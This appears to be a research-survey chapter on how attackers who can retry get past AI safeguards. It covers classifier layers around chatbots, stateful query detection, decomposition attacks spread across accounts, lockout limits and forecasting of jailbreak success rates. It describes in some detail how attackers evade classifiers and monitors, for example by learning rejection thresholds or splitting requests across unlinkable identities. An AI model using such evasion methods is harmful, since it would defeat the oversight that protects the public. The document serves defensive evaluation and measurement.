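The computer-use result shows that a modest extra layer does little to stop an attacker who can keep trying. All of the successes against Opus 5 were in one scenario, where the probes reduced the success rate from about 7.5% per attempt to 3.5%. If attempts are independent, the attacker needs 20 attempts instead of nine for an even chance of success, and is still almost certain to succeed within 200.

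How much a second check helps depends on its quality. In an earlier browser test of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's old safeguards reduced the attack success rate only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while improved ones cut it to 1.4%. VentureBeat reports that for Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface, safeguards lowered the chance of a breach within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%.

### Classifiers around a chatbot

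Anthropic has also added classifiers to chatbots to stop them from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe the system in *Constitutional Classifiers*. A language model generates the classifiers' training examples from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. One classifier screens each request, and another reads the response as the chatbot writes it and can stop it partway.

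The researchers tested the layers on a sample of prompts from people they had paid to attack a prototype. Of these prompts, 14% succeeded against the chatbot's own safety training alone. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and then adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. So the input classifier let through about one in seven of the attacks that beat the chatbot, and the output classifier let through one in four of those that remained. The output classifier may be weaker, or the attacks that beat the input classifier may be unusually hard for the output classifier to catch. Only testing the output classifier without the input classifier could show which explanation is right.

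The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a public product. An improved version, aimed at chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. It cut the success rate of jailbreaks not covered in its training from 86% to under 5%, but it refused noticeably more harmless chemistry questions.

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers had found a way past both classifiers. The input classifier checked only the request and the output classifier only the response, so they could miss exchanges that looked harmless unless the two were read together. These attacks tended to make the chatbot less capable, so getting past the checks didn't guarantee a useful answer. One attack reduced Claude Opus 4's score on hard science questions from 74% to 49%,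 and another reduced it to 32%.

The researchers replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the whole exchange, then developed versions that needed less compute. In the table, a serious breach is an attack that got the model to answer at least six of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Serious breaches | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
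|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

A single check with all the information did at least as well as two that each had half of it. Whether it did better is less certain because the counts are so small. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious breaches on average, and one or none would occur by chance about 12% of the time. The attackers' questions and rewards also changed between tests. The reduction in computing is much clearer.

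These rates can't serve as per-attempt success rates. An attacker who needed only one answer could succeed without causing a serious breach in this sense. The attackers in the reward programme also missed some weaknesses. None of their attacks on the two-stage version produced detailed answers to all eight questions, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks using automated tools and considerable effort.

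The two-stage version saves money and avoids false alarms, but its second stage doesn't multiply the protection as a layered defence usually would. A classifier that needs little compute reads every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a better classifier, and the system refuses an exchange only if both flag it. An attack therefore has to get past only one of them. If each missed 1% of attacks independently, together they would miss 1.99%, about twice as many as one alone. To limit these misses, Cunningham and colleagues set the first stage to flag exchanges very readily, so that it sends about 10% of traffic to the second.

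### Finding checks that fail differently

The final system's first stage is a probe that reads the chatbot's internal activity, rather than the text, while the chatbot writes. On about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers, the probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Pairing the probe with a separate classifier also stopped more attacks than pairing two separate classifiers, even though all three had learned from similar examples. Checks that use different information therefore seem to make more independent mistakes, provided at least one has enough information to recognise the attack.

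Even a human reviewer would have added little to an automated check in an experiment by Anthropic. Each of 1,053 paid testers received one dangerous command among the routine ones that a coding agent asked them to approve. The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands (14%), while auto mode, the automated check, blocked 937 (89.0%). Of the 116 that auto mode missed, the testers caught only six (5%). Requiring both to approve would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%, compared with 90.5% if their mistakes had been independent. People and software evidently found some of the same commands hard to recognise. The commands didn't come from an attacker searching for shared weaknesses, who might have found more.

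Separate checks can also fail together because of the software that connects them. During the 2025 tests, a programming error let the chatbot continue for up to 128 tokens after the output classifier signalled it to stop, which made one attacker appear to have found a universal jailbreak. The classifier had detected the harmful content, so a better classifier wouldn't have helped.

Defenders can make a guided search harder by giving the same refusal whichever check blocks the request, but this is difficult for a chatbot that displays its response as it writes. If the response starts and then stops, the user knows that the request passed the input check. Holding back the whole response until every check has finished would hide this, but users would have to wait longer. Limiting attempts per account gives the attacker fewer chances to use such clues.

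## Can a defender recognise and limit repeated attempts?

The simplest way to stop repeated attempts is to count failures and lock the account after too many, as a cash machine does with wrong PINs. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) set limits of this kind for US government services that use biometrics, such as faces and fingerprints:

- In tests with impostors who don't try to imitate anyone, the system may accept at most one in 10,000, in every demographic group.
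- After five consecutive failures, the user must wait at least 30 seconds before each further attempt. After 50, the system must switch off biometric login and offer another method if the user has one.
- A system that also checks for masks, photographs and other fakes may allow ten failures before the delays begin and 100 before it switches off.

NIST recommends that fewer than 7% of fakes get through in testing. The table shows the chance of at least one success on one account, assuming attempts are independent.

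| Attempts | Impostor who makes no effort (p = 0.01%) | Fake that passes 7% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05% | 30% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 52% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 97% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 99.9% |

The cap works well against a stranger who picks up someone's phone, but not against a good fake. Trying the same mask 100 times would probably succeed less often than the table suggests, because the attempts wouldn't be independent. The delays, though, would add only 45 minutes. NIST acknowledges that the false match rate doesn't account for deliberate impersonation. It therefore allows biometrics only together with a physical device that the user owns. It forbids voice comparison altogether. A cap of five attempts would have done little against the strongest voice attacks, which usually succeeded within three.

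A cap on each account also doesn't limit an attacker's total success. When the risk per account is small,

expected number of accounts breached ≈ accounts × attempts per account × p.

With a million accounts, five attempts on each and p = 1 in 10,000, the attacker gets into about 500 accounts. An attacker who stops at four attempts per account, before any delay begins, still gets into about 400. Requiring a physical device helps more than the cap, because the attacker would have to steal a million phones. NIST also recommends comparing faces and fingerprints on the user's own device, because a central system is open to larger-scale attacks.

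For most other login methods, NIST's limit is 100 consecutive failures. An attacker who makes 100 guesses at a six-digit code has a 0.01% chance of success. But a successful login by the owner should reset the count, so an attacker who made 99 guesses between each of the owner's daily logins would have about a 3.5% chance of success over a year.

Anyone who can trigger a lockout can also use it to keep the real owner out. To reduce this risk, NIST suggests tests that screen out automated programs, waits that grow from 30 seconds to an hour, and checks for unusual behaviour, such as a login from a new location.

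Caps are harder to apply to a chatbot or an image classifier. A refusal doesn't show that the user is an attacker, and an attacker may be able to open another account for free. The defender therefore needs a way to tell which queries belong to the same attack.

### Recognising a search by its similar queries

A stateful defence remembers past queries and judges new ones in their light. Most designs follow the same steps:

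1. Convert the query into a fingerprint, a short summary that changes little when the query changes little.
2. Compare the fingerprint with those of earlier queries.
3. If it is too similar to them, reject the query or ban the account. Otherwise, answer normally.
4. Store the new fingerprint for later comparisons.

This suits attacks on image classifiers, because a guided search sends many slightly different versions of one picture and honest users rarely do. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, a different team from the one behind HopSkipJumpAttack, built what they believe was the first such defence. They trained a neural network E to convert each picture into 256 numbers, so that a picture and a rotated or brightened copy of it would get similar numbers. For each new picture x, the system finds the 50 most similar pictures, x_1 to x_50,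 that the same user has sent before, and calculates the average distance

d(x) = (1/50) · Σ ‖E(x) − E(x_i)‖.

If d(x) is below a threshold, the system bans the user. The researchers set the threshold to flag 0.1% of ordinary pictures. They assumed a banned attacker would open another account and continue, so they measured the defence by the number of accounts an attack used up.

| Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Accounts needed |
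|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 100% | 14,720 | 288 |
| Gradient estimation from labels | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 |
| Gradient estimation, disguised queries | 76% | 13,400 | 97 |

The first two attacks made about 51 queries from each account before the system caught them. The system can't flag anything until it has 50 earlier pictures to compare, so it caught these attacks almost as soon as it could. The third attack used a neural network to make each picture look different while usually keeping its label, which raised the number of queries per account to about 138.

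The defence detects only people who keep working on one picture. Chen and colleagues point out that someone who only needs any one picture to be mislabelled could send unrelated ones. Their classifier was 92% accurate, so getting one mislabelled would take about 13 pictures on average.

Bans are also useless if new accounts are free. In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) assumed that attackers control many accounts. Their defence therefore compares each query with everyone's recent queries, and it rejects suspicious queries instead of banning the sender. It fingerprints each picture as a set of hashes, which are codes calculated from parts of the picture. Near-copies share many hashes, but nobody can work backwards from a hash to the picture.

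Blacklight detected most attacks within two to six queries. When it rejected every query it flagged, the attacks' success rate fell to 0%, compared with 78% to 100% for persistent attackers facing the earlier defence.

### What a rejection reveals

These results did not hold up in later tests. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) tested four stateful defences against attacks that adjust to rejections. This is a different team from the one that studied Beta-distributed success rates. The table shows the results for Blacklight, using six attacks and 100 pictures from each collection.

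| Pictures | All six original attacks | Least successful adjusted attack | Most successful adjusted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 81% | 99% |
| ImageNet | 0% | 38% | 100% |
| Celebrity faces | 0% | 73% | 100% |

The attacks work because each rejection helps the attacker learn how far apart queries must be to avoid being rejected as too similar. The attacker can then continue the search with queries that differ by at least that much.

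Blacklight made attacks only slightly more expensive. One attack on CIFAR-10 pictures typically needed about 900 queries against an undefended classifier and 1,500 against Blacklight. At the prices commercial services charged, the extra queries cost less than a dollar. The largest cost increase, for a label-only attack on ImageNet pictures, was about $18.

A stricter threshold raised the share of ordinary pictures that Blacklight wrongly flagged from 0.2% to 0.9%, but every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. On a service with ten million legitimate queries a day, that change would increase daily wrongful rejections from 20,000 to 90,000. When Blacklight was combined with another stateful defence, attacks still succeeded 63% to 95% of the time.

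Feng and colleagues also considered hiding the rejection by returning a random label. But the attacker might detect the randomness from the pattern of answers, and a random wrong label on an unaltered picture would count as a success for the attacker.

The first defence, which bans accounts, also works less well against newer attacks. These need so few queries that an attacker can succeed with few accounts, even at about 50 queries per account. None of the six attacks needed more than 21 accounts, and two needed only two or three on average. For those two, however, any wrong label counted as success, which is easier to achieve than the targeted attacks in the original tests.

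Text may be harder to search in this way. In a preliminary test, Blacklight reduced the success rate of a word-replacement attack on a text classifier from 100% to 0%. An adjusted attack succeeded 78% of the time but had to alter 20% of the words on average, which a reader might well notice.

Researchers are still improving stateful detection. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) considers attackers who hide their queries among ordinary ones or spread them over several accounts, so that the detector sees only part of the search.

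### When honest users ask for the same things

All these defences rely on an attacker's queries resembling one another more than honest users' queries do. A decomposition attack avoids this resemblance by splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking parts, requesting each separately and combining the answers. Honest programmers may also ask for any of these parts.

In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied what a language-model service can do if an attacker splits a request into parts and sends them from accounts the service can't connect. In their model, the service sees every request, its timing and any links between accounts, but not who combines the answers afterwards. Its records would be identical whether four requests from four accounts came from four programmers or one attacker, so better analysis of those records can't tell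 the two cases apart.

The service can still stop attacks while refusing few honest requests if honest users return under recognisable accounts and attackers appear as newcomers. In one such test, where the service knew exactly what each request provided, it could stop all single-attempt attacks by refusing 0.80% of honest requests for the same parts. When honest users also looked like newcomers, it had to refuse 17.54% of those requests.

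Retries make the second situation worse. Suppose the service can't distinguish attackers from honest users who want the same parts, and everyone retries up to R times. If it refuses a share β of the honest requests, the lowest attack success rate it can achieve is

ASR = 1 − β / (d · [R − (R − 1)β]),

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Here d is the smallest share of these honest users that the service would have to turn away to stop every attack.

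Most of the formula comes from counting honest users' retries. To stop an attacker who tries R times, the service has to refuse all R attempts. It can't tell attackers from honest users, so it also refuses some honest users R times. Suppose 1,000 honest users each need one answer and the service turns away ten of them. If nobody retries, it refuses ten requests out of 1,000, or 1%. If each of the ten tries five times, it refuses 50 requests out of 1,040, or 4.8%. To get back to 1%, it can turn away only about two honest users, so it also stops fewer attackers.

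In general, if the service turns away a share f of honest users, then

β = R·f / (1 − f + R·f), which gives f = β / (R − (R − 1)β).

The attack success rate is 1 − f/d. The table assumes that the service may refuse 1% of these honest requests and that d is 5.06%, a value from the experiments.

| Attempts allowed (R) | Honest users turned away, per 1,000 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 80% |
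| 2 | 5 | 90% |
| 5 | 2 | 96% |
| 16 | 0.6 | 99% |

This deterioration depends on how the service measures the harm to honest users. If it limits the share of people it turns away instead of the share of requests it refuses, R drops out of the formula and retries make no difference.

Attackers who learn are a more basic problem. Suppose a task has four parts, and an attacker has found a way of asking that works half the time for each part. With R independent attempts at each part, the chance of getting all four is (1 − 0.5^R)^4, which is 6% with one attempt, 88% with five and 99.6% with ten. The service can prevent this only by always refusing at least one of the parts, even to honest users.

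To test the theory, Sun and colleagues used 91 programming tasks that commercial models refused outright, 11,393 honest requests for the parts that make up those tasks, and ordinary unrelated requests. They compared ten policies, including no defence. A policy could refuse at most 1% of the honest requests for parts and 0.5% of the unrelated requests. In the main test with one attempt per part, the best practical defence that met both limits let 97.6% of attacks succeed.

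In a more favourable test, two defences held attackers' single-attempt success rates to 9% and 0%, but one retry raised both to about 99%. An automated attacker that learned only from whether its attempts were accepted or refused reached a 99.4% success rate, compared with 47.2% for one that never changed its approach.

The tasks were synthetic, and the researchers generated the honest requests for the same parts, so the results don't show how common such requests are in real traffic, which strongly affects how well a defence works. With only one honest request for each attack request, one practical defence held attack success to 40% on the first attempt, but this rose to 84% within five attempts. Ordinary jailbreaks may also be easier to limit than decomposition attacks, because each attempt asks for something forbidden and fewer honest users are likely to make similar requests.

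### Linking accounts and protecting privacy

A service can miss an attack spread over many accounts if it watches each account separately, but if it pools everyone's queries, it can mistake unrelated people for a single attacker. For example, if thousands of people upload the same viral photograph, a service that checks uploads against a shared store of fingerprints may treat the later ones as part of an attack.

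One of the policies that Sun and colleagues tested had exact information about which part of a task each request would provide. With a separate record for each visible account or group of accounts, it refused no honest requests but stopped no attacks that used fresh identities. With a single record for everybody, it stopped every attack but refused 22% of the honest requests for the same parts.

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) describes a monitor that groups related requests from different accounts and uses a language model to judge whether each group looks like a coordinated attack. In the study, it caught attacks that monitors reading one session at a time tended to miss, and it noticeably delayed only about the slowest 1% of requests. Sun and colleagues adapted the design for their own test, where it stopped no attacks within the limits on refusals.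 Similar requests may be worth investigating together, but their similarity doesn't prove that one person sent them.

Requiring identity documents, payment cards or phone numbers would give stronger evidence, but it would also exclude people who don't have them and discourage people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as someone asking about an illness. Keeping queries for longer helps catch slow attacks, but exposes more personal information if the records leak. Partly for this reason, Chen and colleagues store 256 numbers per picture instead of the picture itself. But a monitor that has to judge the meaning of related requests usually needs readable text.

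Sun and colleagues also mention privacy-preserving credentials, which let people prove they are entitled to use a service without revealing who they are. A service could use them to limit each person's attempts. But if the credentials also hide which queries came from the same person, the service could not review those queries together.

### Raising the cost of an attempt

A defender who can't stop every attack may still be able to make attacks unprofitable. For independent attempts,

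average cost per success ≈ (c + a/n) / p,

where c is the cost of one attempt, a is the cost of opening an account, and n is the number of attempts before a ban. If an attempt costs one cent, accounts are free and p is 0.1%, a success costs about $10. If a new account costs $5 and lasts for ten attempts, a success costs about $510. An honest user pays the $5 once, whereas raising the price of every query would affect honest users and attackers alike.

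Banning users for flagged queries works only if the service rarely bans honest users, whose risk of a wrongful ban grows with every query they send. If a system has an independent 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging each query and bans users at the first flag, an honest user who sends 1,000 queries has a 63% chance of being banned. Waiting for several flags would protect honest users but give attackers more attempts.

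An immediate ban also lets the attacker identify which query caused it, so Chen and colleagues suggest delaying bans. In one version, the delay gives attackers at most 10% more queries per account, so their most successful attack would still need about 88 accounts, down from 97.

Delays between attempts mildly inconvenience an honest user who fails once or twice. With a 30-second delay, 10,000 attempts take three and a half days from one account, but about 50 minutes from 100 accounts used in parallel.

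Chen and colleagues also considered an attacker who avoids bans by waiting or sending unrelated queries until the system deletes the earlier ones. If the system stores queries for 100 hours, an attack that would otherwise trigger 97 detections takes more than a year. If it instead stores the last 10,000 queries, the attack costs about $1,500, compared with $20 without the defence. By the same calculation, one of the newer attacks that triggers only two or three detections would cost $30 to $45, so the $1,500 estimate depended on attacks not improving.

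Reviewing suspicious activity by hand also costs the defender money. Monitors that read one session at a time can catch nearly all attacks that take place within a single session, if they are allowed to wrongly flag 5% of honest sessions. With a million honest sessions a day, reviewers would have to examine 50,000 false alarms daily. Grouping related sessions for review could reduce the work, but it would show reviewers more of each user's activity.

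### Attacks that the defender can't see

None of these measures works if the attacker can run the defence privately, as with a downloaded deepfake detector. An attacker can also develop an attack on a substitute model and hope that it works on the real one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their defence can't detect either kind of attack.

When an attacker prepares pictures on a substitute classifier, the defender sees only the final submission and can only try to make it less likely to succeed. Chen and colleagues used adversarial training against such pictures. Two attack methods had made an undefended classifier mislabel 74% and 59% of pictures. After the training, the error rates fell to 14% and 16%, about the same as the classifier's error rate on unaltered pictures. But that rate had nearly doubled, from 7.8% to 14.6%.

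An attacker can run an open-weight generative model privately, so the developer may not see any of the attempts. The attacker can also retry without limit and keep whatever the model produces.

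## How should a defence be tested when attackers can retry?

Developers who can't stop attackers from retrying can still measure how well a defence withstands retries, but they have to test each target more than once. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 once each, with no jailbreak, and none of their three evaluators counted a success. When they sent the same requests 100 times each, even the evaluator with the lowest count found successes on half of them.

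Comparing attacks on a single attempt can also put them in the wrong order. In the comparison by Feng and colleagues, random letter changes overtook a trained attacking model by the 15th attempt. Nguyen and colleagues reversed a ranking by changing the number and arrangement of attempts. On Vicuna, a method that repeatedly rewords the request succeeded on 64% of requests with up to 25 responses each, while DeepInception, which wraps the request in a fictional story, succeeded on 32% with one response each. When both had at most five responses per request, DeepInception succeeded on 66% and rewording on 16%. The rewording method also went from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

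Ideally, a tester would measure ASR@N at the largest N a real attacker could try. But 10,000 attempts on each of 159 requests is about 1.6 million attempts, so researchers have looked for ways to forecast the result from fewer attempts.

### Forecasting a long attack from a short one

Feng and colleagues' method, called SABER, makes n attempts on each request and predicts the success rate after a larger number, N. It relies on the Beta law, under which the share of requests still unbroken after N attempts is about C · N^(−α) for some constant C. Dividing the unbroken share at N by the share at n removes C, which leaves

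ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) · (n/N)^α.

The tester measures ASR@n directly and estimates α from how successes are spread across requests. If many requests have few or no successes, α is small and the success rate will rise slowly with more attempts.

For example, 100 attempts per request, each with random letter changes, broke about 77% of requests to GPT-4.1-mini. Feng and colleagues fitted α at 0.37, so making ten times as many attempts multiplies the unbroken share by (1/10)^0.37, or about 0.43. This reduces the unbroken share from 23% to about 10%, giving a forecast of 90% broken after 1,000 attempts. The researchers' own forecasts, for which they estimated α afresh from each sample of 100 attempts, averaged 89.4%, compared with a true figure of 92.6%.

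A simpler baseline for comparison with SABER treats each request's observed success rate, p, as its true rate and calculates the chance of at least one success in N attempts as 1 − (1 − p)^N. A request with no successes in 100 attempts is therefore treated as unbreakable. A request with just one success gets an estimated rate of 1%, which makes it practically certain to break within 1,000 attempts under the formula. The baseline's forecast for 1,000 attempts is therefore almost exactly ASR@100, or 77% in this example.

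SABER's forecasts of ASR@1000 were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points across 12 combinations of attack, model and evaluator, compared with 12.04 for the baseline. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25 for SABER, but its abstract gives 1.66, which matches the average of the 12 errors.) SABER's largest error was six points. Nine of its 12 forecasts were too low, so the true risk is likely to be somewhat higher than the forecast.

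The same formula can estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a target success rate:

N ≈ n · [(1 − ASR@n) / (1 − target)]^(1/α).

This estimate is much more sensitive to errors in α. In the example, the attacker needs about 6,000 attempts to reach 95% if α is 0.37, and about 9,900 if α is 0.33. The same difference in α changes the forecast for 1,000 attempts by only one percentage point.

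How a tester divides a limited number of attempts between requests seems to matter less. Making 50 attempts on each of 159 requests gave an average error of 2.15 points, and making 200 attempts on each of 40 requests gave 2.27.

SABER's forecasts can be wrong if some requests are unbreakable, because the formula doesn't allow for them. Feng and colleagues offer a version that does, but 100 attempts can't distinguish a success rate of zero from one of 1 in 10,000. The Beta distribution may also fit badly. It failed their statistical checks in three of the 12 combinations, including the one with the six-point error. If the exponent grows during a long attack, as Biroli found on small open-weight models, the forecast will be too low.

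The method also needs enough successes to estimate α reliably. Even in the hardest of the 12 combinations, the attack succeeded on 72% of requests within 1,000 attempts, but a test of a strong 2026 model might produce only two or three successes, which is too few.

### Forecasting from the most dangerous queries

SABER forecasts what happens when an attacker keeps trying the same requests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied the related problem of what happens when a model receives far more queries than its developer tested. According to Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, an evaluation might use thousands of examples, while a model in public use might process billions of queries a day.

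Their method uses each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a single response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A developer can calculate the probability of a particular harmful text from the probabilities the model assigns to each word, without waiting for the model to produce it. Even if every query in a test fails, the developer can therefore still see which ones came closest to succeeding.

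Jones and colleagues found that p, the highest elicitation probability among n queries, grows predictably with n. Specifically, −log p follows a power law in n, so each tenfold increase in n shrinks −log p by roughly the same factor.

Suppose the most dangerous query in 100 has a probability of 10^(−6), and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a probability of 10^(−4). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in queries, the most dangerous query in 10,000 has a probability of 10^(−2.67), or 0.2%, and the most dangerous in 100,000 has a probability of 10^(−1.78), or 1.7%. The real method plots −log(−log p) against log n, which turns the power law into a straight line, and fits the line to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

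The researchers tested the forecasting method with machine-written queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100,000 queries for each. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. If the true probability is 1%, a forecast within that range could be as low as 0.1%, which would suggest that an attacker needs 693 attempts, rather than 69, for an even chance of success. Across all test sizes, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, so they tended to overstate the risk, unlike SABER's forecasts.

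Most of these tests measured the chance that a model would produce one specific harmful text, although it could give the same information in other words. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole responses and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. In that test, 75% of the method's predictions were correct about whether the most dangerous query would succeed on more than half of attempts.

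A forecast based on ten queries depends heavily on which queries were in the test. Jones and colleagues also forecast for at most about 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested, so they can't say how well the method would work for billions of queries.

Both methods assume that later attempts will be like earlier ones. Jones and colleagues studied only attackers who don't adapt, and SABER assumes the chance of success on each request never changes. Neither method could have predicted the results of Jain and colleagues, whose attackers did much better once they had seen some replies. A developer who changes the model or its filters also has to run the test again.

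### How the evaluator changes the score

Forecasts and direct measurements both depend on the evaluator. The table shows how many of Nguyen and colleagues' 50 unchanged requests each evaluator counted as succeeding at least once in 100 attempts on Llama 2.

| Evaluator | Requests with at least one success |
|---|---|
| Keyword rule: no stock refusal phrase in the response | 100% |
| Classifier trained on human preferences | 80% |
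| Qwen3-30B, scoring how specific and convincing the response is | 50% |
| Informal manual review | about 42% |

The 100% figure means only that every request got at least one response without a listed refusal phrase. Some responses were incoherent text that included words from the request. The manual review results closely matched Qwen3's on the requests that Qwen3 marked as successes, so the true figure is probably between 40% and 50%. But the review relied on one author's subjective judgement, and nobody had checked Qwen3's accuracy on this task.

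Evaluators make different mistakes on different attacks, so a tester can't correct for a lenient one by subtracting a fixed amount. Across three models, the classifier rated no DeepInception attempts as successful, while Qwen3 rated 37% as successful. For requests translated into languages with little training text, the classifier rated 63% as successful and Qwen3 rated 3%.

An evaluator's false alarms also add up over a long test. By the retry formula, an evaluator that wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses will report at least one false success in 63% of 100-attempt runs, if its mistakes are independent. To keep that figure below 5%, it can wrongly flag at most about one harmless response in 2,000 for runs of 100 attempts, or one in 200,000 for runs of 10,000.

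It is easier to have people check every flagged response, as Hughes and colleagues did, and to continue the run whenever they overrule a flag. People also need to read a sample of the responses the evaluator didn't flag, because these may include successful attacks it missed.

### Succeeding once or succeeding every time

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, argue that many published jailbreaks work once but fail when repeated, so they count an attack as successful only if it passes every check. If a prompt succeeds with probability p on each of k independent attempts, it succeeds on all of them with probability p^k. The table compares this measure with the usual ones for ten attempts.

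| Measure | Question it answers | Result if p = 30% | Result if p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR@1 | Will an attacker with one chance succeed? | 30% | 90% |
| ASR@10 | Will an attacker with ten chances succeed at least once? | 97% | practically 100% |
| Ten out of ten | Does the attack work every time? | 0.0006% | 35% |

The 30% figure is realistic because successful text prompts from the Best-of-N experiments worked again that often on average. The every-time measure is most useful for judging an attack that other people will copy and use without retrying.

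When Monteuuis and colleagues required ten harmful verdicts from a judge instead of one, the success rates of attacks on open-weight models fell by 12 to 24 percentage points. PAIR's rate fell from 96% to 80%. The drop disappeared when they set the judge's randomness to zero, so it seems to come from the judge giving different verdicts on the same response, not from the model refusing when asked again. Crescendo, an attack that escalates over a conversation, had a ten-verdict success rate of 86% with the judge's randomness at zero and 32% at the highest setting tested.

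These results are good evidence that judges can be unreliable, but they don't show how often an attack would work again on the model itself. Setting the judge's randomness to zero makes its verdicts consistent, but it may still make the same mistake every time.

On commercial services, even a randomness setting of zero doesn't guarantee identical answers. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two Anthropic models at that setting. The responses matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5, but only 58.5% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Testers therefore can't assume that one attempt per prompt is enough at this setting.

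### What zero successes prove

*What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes a public challenge, hackmyclaw, in which anyone could email an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 and try to make it reveal the contents of a secret file. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, and nobody got the secret.

No number of failures can show that the per-attempt success rate, p, is zero, but it can limit how high p is likely to be. For independent attempts, the 95% upper bound is the value of p at which n attempts would all fail only 5% of the time:

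p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

For 6,000 failures, the bound is 0.05%. For 100 failures, it is 3.0%, which is lower than the 3.6% given earlier because the earlier figure comes from a two-sided interval. The last column of the table shows the chance of at least one success in 1,000 further attempts if p equals the bound.

| Attempts so far, all failed | 95% upper bound on p | Chance of success in 1,000 more |
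|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | practically 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 95% |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 39% |
| 60,000 | 0.005% | 5% |

The 39% is the highest risk reasonably consistent with the results, and the actual risk could be far lower. To show that the risk over the next 1,000 attempts is no more than about 5%, a tester would need nearly 60,000 attempts without a success. Irarrázaval spent more than $500 processing the emails, or about eight cents each, so a test of that size would cost about $5,000.

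The bound also assumes that attempts were independent, which wasn't fully true in the challenge. One person sent 20 variations in four minutes. At first the assistant read emails in batches, and obvious attacks at the start of a batch made it more likely to treat the rest as suspicious. Irarrázaval later changed the set-up so that it read each email separately. After about 500 emails, the assistant also wrote in its memory that the volume suggested a coordinated security exercise, a warning that an assistant facing one real attacker wouldn't have.

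The 0.05% applies to an average email, and some senders were probably much more skilled than others. If experts sent only 60 of the emails, their 60 failures would be consistent with a success rate of up to about 5% per email.

The senders also had almost no feedback to learn from, because Irarrázaval had told the assistant not to reply. Answering every email would have cost too much. He thinks an exchange of 20 emails would be more dangerous than 20 separate attempts. The same model did far worse in the graphical-interface test that VentureBeat reported, where attackers with up to 200 attempts usually got past it. The tasks were different, but the contrast shows why a result of zero in one setting is weak evidence about another.

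### What a usable report states

Nguyen et al. and Monteuuis et al. both propose lists of what researchers should disclose. To judge how well a defence would withstand retries, a reader needs at least the following.

- Budget. The report should give the number of targets, the number of attempts on each and the rule for stopping, with success rates at several values of N. Nguyen and colleagues also recommend sending the unaltered requests as many times as the attack's versions, to separate the effect of the attack from the effect of asking again.
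- Feedback. Readers need to know whether attackers saw nothing, a yes or no, a score or the full reply.
- Adaptation. The report should say whether attackers knew how the defence worked and could change their methods to suit it. Most of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues re-tested had looked almost perfect against attacks that didn't adapt.
- Evaluator. The report should name the evaluator and its version, define success, and give the evaluator's randomness setting and its error rate on responses that people have labelled. It should also disclose whether the evaluator guided the attack. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, Qwen3-30B graded PAIR's attempts during the search and also gave one of the final scores, so PAIR may have exploited its mistakes.
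- Cost. Equal numbers of responses can hide large differences in computing. One attack in the same study used a single final response per request, but its search could consider up to 128,000 candidate additions to the prompt. The report should count the calls to every model involved, along with the money and time spent.
- Uncertainty. The report should give the numbers of successes and attempts as well as percentages, with an interval even when there were no successes. Researchers should repeat the whole experiment if they can, because 100 responses from one run don't show how much the result would vary between runs. A forecast should state the largest number of attempts that the researchers actually made.
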